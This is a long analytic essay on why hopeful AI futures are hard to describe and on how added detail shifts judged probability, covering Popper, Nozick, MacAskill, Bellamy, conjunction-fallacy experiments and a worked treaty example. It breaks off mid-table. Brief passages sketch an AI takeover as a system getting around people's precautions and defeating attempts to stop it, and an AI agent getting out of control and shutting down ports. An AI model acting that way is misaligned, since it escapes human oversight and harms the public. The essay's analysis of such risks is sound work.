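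*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly every system of values counts extinction, mass suffering and permanent loss of control as failures, while a positive vision requires judgements on which people "extensively disagree". In *Utopia and Violence* (1948), the philosopher Karl Popper offered a reason why people agree more readily about evils than about ideals. Poverty, war and disease exist now, and people who suffer from them can describe them to others. An ideal society exists only in dreams, so nobody can check a description of it against experience.

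Popper's argument works well for the evils he had in mind but less well for AI catastrophes, which, like good AI futures, nobody has experienced. People know what death and tyranny are like, so they can agree that a future containing them would be terrible. But they have no experience of how a superintelligence might cause either, so any agreement is only about the outcome, and every step leading to it remains open to dispute.

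### Blueprints

Popper worried more that a blueprint for a whole society would lead to violence than that it would be unpopular. He pointed out that no scientific method can show which ideal society is best, yet a blueprint requires people to work towards one ideal for a long time, during which some will disagree and others will change their minds. If the aim changes halfway, the steps already taken may lead in the wrong direction, so the planners are under pressure to crush their rivals and silence critics. Popper recommended attacking particular evils directly instead, for example with a minimum income, hospitals and schools.

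Popper's argument is weakest in its claim that planners cannot revise their ideal as they go. Changing a long plan halfway is costly, but governments often do it, usually without violence. Karnofsky adds that strong opinions about how people should live today carry the same risk, yet people don't generally think it naive to hold them. Popper's argument is a strong objection to forcing a detailed vision on people who reject it, but a much weaker objection to writing one down so that they can criticise it.

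Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, had a deeper objection to blueprints. He held that genuine goods conflict with one another, as liberty does with equality and justice with mercy, and that there is no single scale for trading them off. In his view, no society could have all of them in full, even in principle. If Berlin was right, detail can reduce support for a vision even among people who share the same values. Someone can promise both liberty and equality in a slogan, but describing the tax system and the schools means showing how much of each people would give up. However, Berlin's argument only rules out a perfect society, and most hopeful writing about the future doesn't need one. A society could still have more liberty and more equality than the present one.

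There is also some evidence that ideals vary less than Popper supposed. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) sampled people in Australia, China, Britain and the United States and found that they mostly converged on a small number of utopias. These were a modern green society, a return to primitive life, a futuristic society and a religious one. The same types appeared across countries, though in different proportions. Still, someone who wants to live without modern technology is unlikely to support the same detailed plan as someone who wants to live among robots.

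Nearly everyone agrees that hunger and cancer are evils, but such agreement is unusual. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI, includes a table of moral catastrophes that people with different outlooks see in the present world. For opponents of abortion, the catastrophe is more than 70 million abortions a year; for some religious believers, the spread of atheism; for many socialists, capitalism; and for people who think borders are unjust, the restriction of immigration. Other people see much of what is on the list as progress or freedom.

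### Describing the rules instead of the life

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick lists a few dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and argues that no one kind of life could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people can set up whatever communities they like, join any that will accept them, and leave when they want. Founders can plan their community in as much detail as they wish, because anyone who dislikes the details can live somewhere else.

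Nozick's framework deals with the loss of supporters, but a world defined by choice is hard to picture, as Karnofsky says. The framework is also not neutral, since it rules out from the start the view that everyone should live under one faith. *Mapping Positive Visions* raises a practical difficulty as well. Somebody has to protect the right to leave, even against very powerful communities, and nobody can be free to leave the authority of whoever does that. A writer who described how this authority worked would be describing a government, and would face disagreement again.

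William MacAskill, another philosopher, proposes specifying even less about the future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education keeps many careers open. His provisional list of its features includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low risk of catastrophe. He would also want many different futures to remain possible, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

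MacAskill rejects utopian blueprints because each generation's idea of a perfect society has tended to appall later generations. But he thinks Popper's approach of fixing urgent problems one by one would fail during a rapid transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems would arrive together. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer, and a list of problems wouldn't show which goal matters more.

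People with opposite ideals could both support most of MacAskill's list, which is its great advantage over a blueprint. They might agree less about keeping options open. Someone already sure what the best society is has little reason to wait while others reflect, and may think some options should be closed. The list also gives readers no more to picture than Nozick's framework does. MacAskill says that only a "sufficiently-specified" version could guide decisions, so some of the contested detail would have to be put back.

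### Value as a product of factors

A third explanation is that a good outcome needs many things to go right, while a single failure is enough for a bad one. *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill co-wrote, illustrates this with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and very few animals suffer. Such a world could still have lost most of the value it might have had. Its people might own conscious digital minds as people now own software, or they might have let whoever got there first take the resources of other star systems. The population might also be far too small or far too large, depending on which theory of population ethics is true.

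To see how one flaw can do so much damage, suppose that the value V of a future is the product of five scores between 0 and 1, for happiness, freedom, variety, safety and the treatment of digital minds:

V = happiness × freedom × variety × safety × digital minds.

A future that scores 1 on four of these and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.82, but its V is only 0.1. A future that scores 0.8 on all five has a higher V of 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

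Forethought calculates how the value of the future, V, would be distributed if it were the product of five independent random scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average V is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and only one in a thousand gets above about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best realistic outcome, only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much.

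The 1.5% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the factors still multiply but a society always does equally well on all five, perhaps because the same wise institutions look after them all, then by the same standard about 13% of futures are at least half as good as the best. If value is the average of five independent scores instead of their product, the figure is about 69%. So the main question is whether the factors multiply.

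Forethought's case for multiplying rests partly on individual lives. A person with good health, friends and money who suffers from severe depression is only one problem away from an excellent life, but may be no better off than most people. This reasoning is persuasive for depression but less so for a lack of money, which good friends and an absorbing job can partly make up for. The model also conflicts with intuition. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, concedes that its authors would instinctively prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of a truly best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They conclude that the instinct is mistaken, but someone who trusts it should conclude that the common-sense utopia already has more than a tenth of the value of the best future.

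Most people don't seem to want the maximum anyway. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* (Kashima and Fernando) describes surveys in which people in many countries rated their ideal society from 0 to 100 on qualities such as friendliness, freedom, equality of opportunity and technology. Combined national scores ran from about 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. A world that scored 0.84 on each of five factors would have a V of only 0.42. People may therefore be entirely satisfied with a future that has a low value in the multiplicative model, and a writer who wants to convince them doesn't need to describe one that scores higher.

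### From few good futures to few good descriptions

Even if nearly ideal futures are rare, explaining why they are hard to describe also requires an assumption about how people read. No writer can mention everything, so readers fill in the rest. If a future's value is the product of several factors, one bad guess can make the whole future seem bad. A writer can create a dystopia by making just one factor bad. In Brave New World, Huxley gives his characters peace, wealth and comfort but takes away their freedom to choose. A utopian writer has to reassure readers about every factor, and readers can dispute each reassurance.

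This explains the appeal of dystopias better than that of catastrophes. Many of the flaws that Forethought lists would leave people content and unaware that anything was wrong, unlike the catastrophe in *The Terminator*. An AI takeover may itself require many things to happen. The system has to be capable enough, have aims that conflict with people's, get around their precautions and defeat their attempts to stop it. A single failure can make a future worse than it might have been without causing a disaster.

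Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in stories leads people to expect a plan to succeed rather than fail, which points in the opposite direction from the structural argument. The many ways a good future can fail make it less probable, but they also make its failure harder to narrate. Someone who hears how a society will reach a good future may well overrate its chances, then lose interest when told about daily life there.

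If that is right, writers with a hopeful vision ought to spend most of their effort describing the path to it. But according to *Mapping Positive Visions*, positive visions of AI tend to describe where society ends up and skip the dangerous period in which AI is already powerful and the institutions to manage it are incomplete. That period is the part readers would find easiest to believe and planners most need.

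Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that a narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them. But the engineers had seen birds, could tell at once whether a machine had left the ground, and could try again after a crash, whereas people aiming for the best possible society would first have to recognise it.

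### *Looking Backward*

Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) is a counterexample to much of this. Its narrator, Julian West, is a rich Bostonian who falls into a hypnotic sleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. His host, Dr Leete, explains at length how the country now works. The nation is the only employer. Everyone serves in an "industrial army" from 21 to 45 and receives the same annual income on a card. Unpleasant jobs have shorter hours, people collect meals from public kitchens or eat in public dining houses, and live music comes into the home by telephone. The book sold hundreds of thousands of copies within a few years, and readers founded more than 150 clubs to promote its programme.

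By Karnofsky's standards, *Looking Backward* should have failed. Little happens in it apart from conversation and a mild romance, and its industrial army is about as homogeneous as a society can be. It is less alien than *Walden Two*, though, because Dr Leete's household has the manners of a respectable Victorian family. Orwell's idea about contrast explains the book's appeal better. Bellamy compares the society of 1887 to a coach that the poor drag along a road while the rich ride on top, and near the end West dreams that he is back among the slums and is horrified. Readers who had lived through the strikes and slumps of the 1870s and 1880s could also contrast the utopia with their own experience. But Orwell was plainly wrong about these readers when he called favourable utopias "invariably unappetising".

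Experiments only partly support the idea of contrast. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) asked people to imagine an ideal society and then compare present society with it. These people were more willing to work for social change than others who thought about the present first. But Kashima and Fernando report that people who only imagined the ideal society were just as willing, so Bellamy might have been as persuasive without the nightmare.

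The novel did lose supporters by being specific. William Morris, a fellow socialist, disliked its centralised, mechanical life so much that he wrote a rival utopia, *News from Nowhere*, full of craftsmen and small communities. The novel sold hundreds of thousands of copies in a country of about 63 million people, so fewer than one American in a hundred had bought it. Detail can drive away most of the public and still leave enough enthusiasts to start a movement. The argument from disagreement is sound about how widely a vision is supported, but it leaves out how strongly the remaining supporters feel. A vague vision may avoid objections without inspiring anyone enough to join a club.

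Bellamy also described a path to his utopia. Dr Leete explains that businesses merged into ever larger trusts until the nation took over the last and largest, with public approval and without violence. Since trusts really were forming in the 1880s, readers could see the first step and had only to imagine it continuing. Bellamy presents success as the kind of chain of likely steps that Tversky and Kahneman describe, and writes almost nothing about how the takeover might have gone wrong. By 2000 no American government had come close to attempting such a takeover. The clubs faded within a few years without ever holding national power, so Popper's fear that believers in a blueprint would turn to violence was never properly tested.

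### Changing a few things about today

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky suggests starting from the present and changing a little at a time. The most cautious version is today's world without cancer. A reader can then remove other diseases, hunger and violence. At the far end is a world of constant pure pleasure, which most people find repellent. Karnofsky describes two worlds in between. In the first, nobody needs to work for food or medicine, and people make art, games and scientific discoveries far beyond today's. An artist might create a "song" in which the listener lives through fifty years of someone's life, including a marriage and its collapse, and then walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune. People still compete, get jealous and fail. The second world is the same, except that nearly everyone is much calmer, and Karnofsky admits that it already sounds a little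 duller and stranger.

He doesn't expect any one of these worlds to satisfy everybody. His favourite is a waiting room with a door to each of them, where people can choose one, arrange to reconsider later, and add new worlds of their own. This is close to Nozick's framework but easier to imagine, because the reader has already seen what is behind the doors.

Describing a future as today's world without cancer makes it feel less alien, because readers can fill in the rest from their own lives. It also keeps supporters, at least at first, because almost nobody will defend cancer. But a future that keeps most of the present also keeps its flaws, including the factory farms that Forethought thinks may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If a future's value is the product of several factors, today's world without cancer could be easy to like and still have only a small part of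 the value that was possible.

Karnofsky offers these worlds as things to want, not as predictions. "The same as today, but without cancer" would be an extremely precise forecast, because it implies that nothing else changes. But curing cancer would itself change other things, since people would live longer, retire for longer and need different hospitals. If AI had found the cure, it would presumably have been put to other uses too, and *Mapping Positive Visions* expresses doubt that a world in which AI fixes the obvious problems and leaves everything else alone could last.

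## How added detail changes the judged likelihood of a future

People can easily accept a future that is just today's world without cancer, although everything else would be very unlikely to stay the same. Adding detail can even make a future seem more probable, though by the conjunction rule each new claim can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with dozens of problems, several about events that had not yet happened.

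### The 1983 scenario experiments

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale that ran from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. The invasion and suspension together were judged more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though they could not both happen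 without the suspension happening.

That April, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had answered similar questions. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. In another pair of questions, the average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The increase was smaller than in the Polish case, perhaps because anyone who thinks about a huge fall in consumption already thinks of high prices.

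Adding a motive can make an event seem likelier, just as adding a cause can. In another problem, 171 students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of what the police might find out about him. For half of the students, the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and 23% of them ranked this above his being a drug addict. For the other half, the item added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction, even though the longer statement excludes killings for any other reason, such as revenge or self-defence.

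### Why a cause makes its effect seem more likely

Suppose a forecaster in 1982 thought there was a 1% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland, and a 30% chance that relations would break down if it did. Those estimates imply a 0.3% chance of both. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a number like the 30% comes to mind first, because people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. The forecaster then adjusts downwards from 30%, but not far enough.

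One of their experiments on heart attacks fits this account. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Most gave a higher number for the combination, though it can't be more common than heart attacks alone, and these students' estimates for it averaged 45%. Other students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their estimates averaged 59%. If the first group had misread the combination question as this one, the two averages should have been about the same. The 45% average is closer to what one would expect if they had started near 59% and come part of the way down.

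The effect depends largely on the link between the two events. When students compared "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" with the same statement plus "and he is over 55 years old", 58% thought the longer one more probable. The figure fell to 29% when the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G. From their problems about crimes, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive makes a crime seem more probable if the motive explains the crime, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people unprompted. The invasion of Poland had similar qualities. It was believable because the country had been under martial law since December 1981, but someone asked only about diplomatic relations might not have thought of it.

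A detail can also raise the estimate without supplying a cause, if it matches what people already believe about the subject. In the best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. An AI scenario in which a company with a reputation for recklessness does something reckless could seem more likely for the same reason.

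### Whether the detail gives readers new information

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Readers of the longer question may have learned of a believable route to a diplomatic break that they would otherwise have missed. If so, 0.47% might have been the better estimate, and the forecasters who gave 0.14% might have gone wrong because they had too little detail. The two averages can't both be right, since a break for any reason is at least as likely as a break after an invasion, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong.

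This objection does not work when people see both versions, because they all have the same information. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won Wimbledon five times in a row, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that he reached the 1981 final and to rank several results by likelihood. He seemed so strong that 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. Physicians made the same kind of error about patients, ranking an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone in 91% of direct comparisons.

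Readers who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter statement to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, gives two replies. First, most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even those who once demonstrated against nuclear power, so readers should still judge "bank teller" more likely on that reading. Second, the error also appears when no one sees both statements. Students who saw only the longer statement about Linda ranked it about one place higher, on average, than other students ranked the shorter one among the same alternatives.

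In the Linda problem, the average rankings were nearly identical whether people saw one version or both. A critic could attribute the effect to new information when people see one version and to ambiguous wording when they see both, but it would be quite a coincidence for two unrelated causes to produce the same pattern.

The objection does suggest a useful check for readers of scenarios. If a story about a cyberattack reveals a route to AI catastrophe that the reader had overlooked, the reader should also raise their estimate for AI catastrophe in general, to at least their estimate for the story. A reader who is willing to raise only the estimate for the story has been persuaded by its detail without learning anything about the overall risk.

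### "And", "probable" and counting people

People favour added detail even in a bet that doesn't mention what is "probable". This matters because people who know how chances combine might still call a detailed story more "probable" if they take the word to mean something like "plausible", and they would then be right to prefer the better story. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The instructions contained neither the word "probable" nor an "and" between two claims. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the start, which made it look more typical of a mostly green die, but it could win only if the shorter sequence did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one.

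Wording and training affect how often people favor the longer statement. When students chose which statement about Linda to bet on, 56% picked the longer one, compared with 85% when they judged probability. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the longer statement as more likely.

Counting helps much more with some problems. In the heart attack survey, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men had had a heart attack and how many both were over 55 and had had one. When students also estimated the number of men over 55, 11% made the error. A reader's comment on *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by Yudkowsky, gives a similar figure of 13% from work by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Gigerenzer thinks that people reason better about counts because for most of human history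 they learned from counting real events.

But counting does not always remove the effect. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated an experiment that Kahneman had designed with one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig. Each of the 1,032 participants saw a single description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit it. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Some people could have taken the second phrase to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, so another group read "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules that out. Their average estimate was 19.6.

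The same participants made no such error about James, a college dropout who came from a family of artists and had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. They expected 18.4 of 100 people like him to be Republicans and 15.2 to be both Republicans and artists. This may be because the added detail fitted James less well. Participants expected 58 of 100 people like Linda to be feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James to be artists.

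Counting probably works in the heart attack survey because each person answers both questions and can see that the men over 55 with heart attacks are among the men with heart attacks. Participants who estimated only one number for Linda had nothing to compare it with. Someone who reads a single detailed story about AI has no comparison either, so asking "in how many of 100 possible futures?" might not help much unless the reader also counts the futures in which the outcome happens some other way.

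### Real elections and slower thinking

People also make this error about real events that matter to them. In the two days before the 2024 American presidential election, Miao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy*, asked participants how likely they thought various election results were, along with changes in unemployment and the country's health ranking by the following September, and combinations of two of these events. The final sample had 1,148 people. When both events in a combination were good or both were bad from the participant's point of view, such as a Harris victory and lower unemployment for a Democrat, participants rated the combination over five percentage points likelier than one of its parts in more than 60% of estimates. They did so in nearly 30% of estimates when the combination mixed good and bad.

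Participants also showed the error when they priced bets that paid $5 if an event happened. They priced a combination more than 25 cents above one of its parts in about 43% of cases when its events were all good or all bad, and in about 33% when they were mixed. These totals are hard to interpret because some of the apparent errors may be careless answers. Someone who chose prices at random would appear to make the error about 60% of the time. But carelessness should affect both kinds of combination equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. For bets, the gap was almost absent among Republicans, which suggests it isn't universal.

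If people treat AI futures in the same way, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures in which everything goes well or everything goes badly, relative to mixed ones in which, for example, AI cures diseases but also puts many people out of work. A uniformly good or bad future may be easier to believe because it seems to have a single cause, such as good or bad leadership.

Slowing down may help with some of these judgements. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) gave adults problems about people's characters and about a game. In the game, a single player won by drawing a chip of the right colour, while a two-player team won only if both members drew one. Adults who made more errors about the game tended to make more errors about people. When 76 adults thought aloud, they made fewer errors about people but no fewer about the game.

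These experiments are fairly strong evidence that a fitting detail can make a future seem more likely, to experts as well as students, and that misunderstood words are not the whole reason. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that they built their problems to produce the error. Details that clash with the rest of a story also tend to lower its judged probability, as they should. For example, students thought it less likely that a man was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby than they thought either claim by itself.

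### Treating each detail as a cost

In his 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky says the forecasters in Istanbul should have recoiled from the word "and", even though none of them saw both questions. He wants readers to feel every added detail as a burden and to ask how the author could know it. If a futurist describes a war that begins when China refuses to obey an arms-control agreement, the reader should ask why it would be China. Evidence for one claim in a story also doesn't by itself support the others. For example, evidence that AI can write good code isn't evidence that a particular government will steal that AI.

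Yudkowsky suggests adding up the improbability of a story's details, measured in bits, instead of averaging it. A claim with probability 1/2 has one bit of improbability, and each further halving adds another, so a claim with probability 1/16 has four. A story that makes both claims has five bits, which is a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Adding the bits is correct only if the claims are independent.

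That qualification matters a great deal for AI scenarios. A story might say that a company trains a powerful system, and then that the system runs in large data centres. Once the first claim is true, adding the second barely lowers the story's probability, however much the author writes about the data centres. Yudkowsky also thinks that the forecasters should have cut their estimate for the Polish story by a factor of at least four, from 0.47% to about 0.12%. That correction depends on the other group's estimate of 0.14% being roughly right. If that group had failed to think of Poland, it needed to raise its estimate, and Yudkowsky does suggest that thinking about possible reasons for a break might have helped.

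### Listing the parts of a category

Some detail adds no new commitment. "An AI catastrophe" and "an AI catastrophe caused by terrorists, by an accident, by the AI itself or by anything else" describe exactly the same set of events, so they must be equally probable. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler argue that people tend to judge the second description more probable, because they attach probabilities to descriptions instead of to events. According to the theory, each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against an alternative B is

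s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose that, for one reader, "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 8. The reader judges the chance of catastrophe to be 2/10, or 20%. If a list of causes reminds the reader of possibilities that the short description did not, the support for "an AI catastrophe" might rise to 3.5, and the judged chance to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If the reader instead sees a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and this raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 12, the judged chance falls to 2/14, or about 14%. An author can therefore move readers in either direction by giving a detailed list for only one side.

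The theory also predicts that when exactly one of three or more outcomes must happen, people's separate estimates for them will add up to more than 100%. Another possible explanation for such totals is that people take a listed outcome as a hint that the researcher considers it likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's telephone number. The digit couldn't be a hint, but the averages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. As in the heart attack survey, the effect was smaller when people estimated frequencies than when they estimated probabilities.

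However, listing examples doesn't always raise estimates. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of a category didn't change its judged probability, and listing unusual ones lowered it. This is probably because people judge the whole category by the examples listed. If so, a warning about "AI that turns the planet into paperclips, or any other AI catastrophe" could persuade fewer people than a warning about AI catastrophe. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also describe conditions in which people's estimates for a complete set of outcomes add up to less than 100%.

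Giving each item its own number can also lower the judged total. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, repeated an experiment in which everyone has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. Some participants read that all of the infections came from one kind of flea, while others read separate percentages for seven kinds, which added up to 58%. Those who saw seven percentages judged infection less likely, largely because a minority gave very low answers. Most still answered close to 58%. Some of the minority had averaged the percentages, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. People who mentioned the 58% when they explained their answers showed no effect.

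If an author lists twenty separate routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance, some readers may think the overall risk is about 1%. Stating the total next to the list would help prevent this.

### Imagining an event

People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. The median was 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although these include every seven-letter word ending in "-ing". The ending makes words easier to recall, and students mistook that ease for a larger number of words.

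Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. They already knew who the candidates were and that either could win, so they learned nothing new by imagining the result. Their change of mind is therefore harder to defend as learning than the forecasters' higher estimate for the Polish story.

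Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues showed in 1985 that the effect can reverse. Students read about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy, and others read about harder ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Students who tried to imagine having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. Those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. They seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the illness as a sign that it wouldn't happen.

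Some AI futures are much easier to imagine than others. An army of robots is easy to picture, though that is no evidence that anyone will build one. It is hard to picture a training process that gives a system slightly wrong goals, or a superintelligence with ideas that no human has had. If these results apply to AI, asking people to imagine the dangers that are hard to picture could lead them to judge those dangers less likely.

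### Multiplying down to almost nothing

Someone who knows about the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake and judge a detailed future too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but betting markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

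A low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people. The estimates for the later stages are harder to defend, because each should assume that Trump has survived the earlier stages. A candidate who has won the early contests and outlasted most of his rivals is evidently much stronger than he looked at the start, so he has a better chance at the next stage. Arbital points out that even people who know this in principle find it hard to raise their estimates enough when they have only imagined the earlier wins.

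Other causes of the error also make the estimate too low. People avoid extreme probabilities, so someone who never goes above 80% for a single step will give a ten-step plan at most an 11% chance and a twenty-step plan about 1%, whatever the steps are. A sceptic can always lower the estimate further by dividing a step in two. Some steps also aren't necessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates before the convention to avoid the struggle that was supposed to be the sixth stage.

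Arbital quotes Yudkowsky's advice never to estimate a outcome's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, which seems too strong. The multiplication is sound, and the errors come from poor estimates and overlooked routes to the same outcome. Someone who stops using steps altogether has to judge the story as a whole, which is how the forecasters in Istanbul went wrong.

### A worked example

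One claim about the future is that by the end of 2030 the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting the training of the most powerful AI systems. In one story of how this happens, an AI agent gets out of control and shuts down ports in both countries. The two governments then open talks, agree on a way to check that neither side cheats, and sign. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

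A reader caught up in the story puts the chance of a treaty after such an accident at 24%, then lowers the estimate to 15% after remembering that the accident might not happen. A reader who distrusts stories makes a checklist instead, but estimates each step from today's relations between the two countries. The third column of the table gives a more careful estimate of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The last column tracks 1,000 possible futures through those steps.

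| Step | Hasty checklist | Careful estimate | Futures remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious AI accident harms both countries by the end of 2028 | 20% | 20% | 200 |
| The two governments open talks on a treaty | 30% | 60% | 120 |
| They agree on a way to check compliance | 25% | 50% | 60 |
| They sign by the end of 2030 | 40% | 80% | 48 |

The hasty checklist gives 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.6%. The careful one gives 4.8%, eight times as much, because governments that have just suffered the same disaster are more likely to talk than they are today, and are likely to sign once they have solved the problem of cheating. The first reader's 15% is about three times too high. The chance of a treaty is 24% only if an accident has happened, and four-fifths of the futures contain no such accident.

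Neither reader has considered a treaty without an accident. Leaders might sign one because they fear losing control of AI, or because both sides want to save money. If this happens in 5% of the 800 futures with no accident, it adds 40 treaties to the 48, making 88 in 1,000, or about 9%. The story about the ports is much less likely. If one in ten serious accidents involves ports, and those accidents lead to treaties as often as any others, the story has a probability of about 0.5%.

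A careful reader would then compare the estimates with history. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, so rival powers can reach an agreement soon after a crisis. Both countries also signed an agreement soon after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to warn other countries about nuclear accidents, but it did not limit reactors. These cases make the estimate of 24% after an accident look possible but perhaps too high, since a modest agreement is much easier to reach than one that restricts what each side can build.

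The answer depends heavily on the guesses. With a 10% chance of an accident, a 15% chance of a treaty after one and a 2% chance without one, the total is about 3%. With 40%, 35% and 8%, it is about 19%. The reader might reasonably settle on 9%, or a little less given Chernobyl. They would learn more from finding out whether inspectors could detect a secret training run than from adding another scene to the story.

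## What vivid and personal stories do to public concern

A story can make a danger feel closer, make it seem more likely, or increase support for a policy, and it can do any one of these without the others. Psychologists use the term "psychological closeness" for how near and personally relevant a possible event feels. Someone who reads about a family unable to buy food during a long cyberattack may find the danger much more real, and worry about it more, but still consider it improbable. Whether that reader wants the government to spend more on security also depends on whether the spending would help and what else the money could buy.

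### Stories about one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured closeness and policy support in two large experiments. In each, some participants wrote a story about their own lives after a failure that better policy might have prevented. They first answered questions about their circumstances, which an AI system used to write an opening, predict how the event would affect that person and sketch a plot. The participant saw only the opening and continued it. Whenever the participant paused, the system suggested the next few words, and participants accepted about one suggestion in six. The suggestions mostly added physical detail and kept the plot moving, while participants supplied most of the thoughts and feelings.

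The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes working with an AI to write a story in which they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. A third group used the same writing system as the first to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. Comparing the first group with the second tests whether a personal story has more effect than an ordinary one, and comparing it with the third shows how much of the effect comes from simply writing with an AI.

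The second experiment had 894 participants and the same design, but the co-writers imagined a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. The expert-written story came from a NATO workshop. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the co-writers scored than each of the other groups.

| Measure | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Read an expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
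| Closeness | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Read an expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
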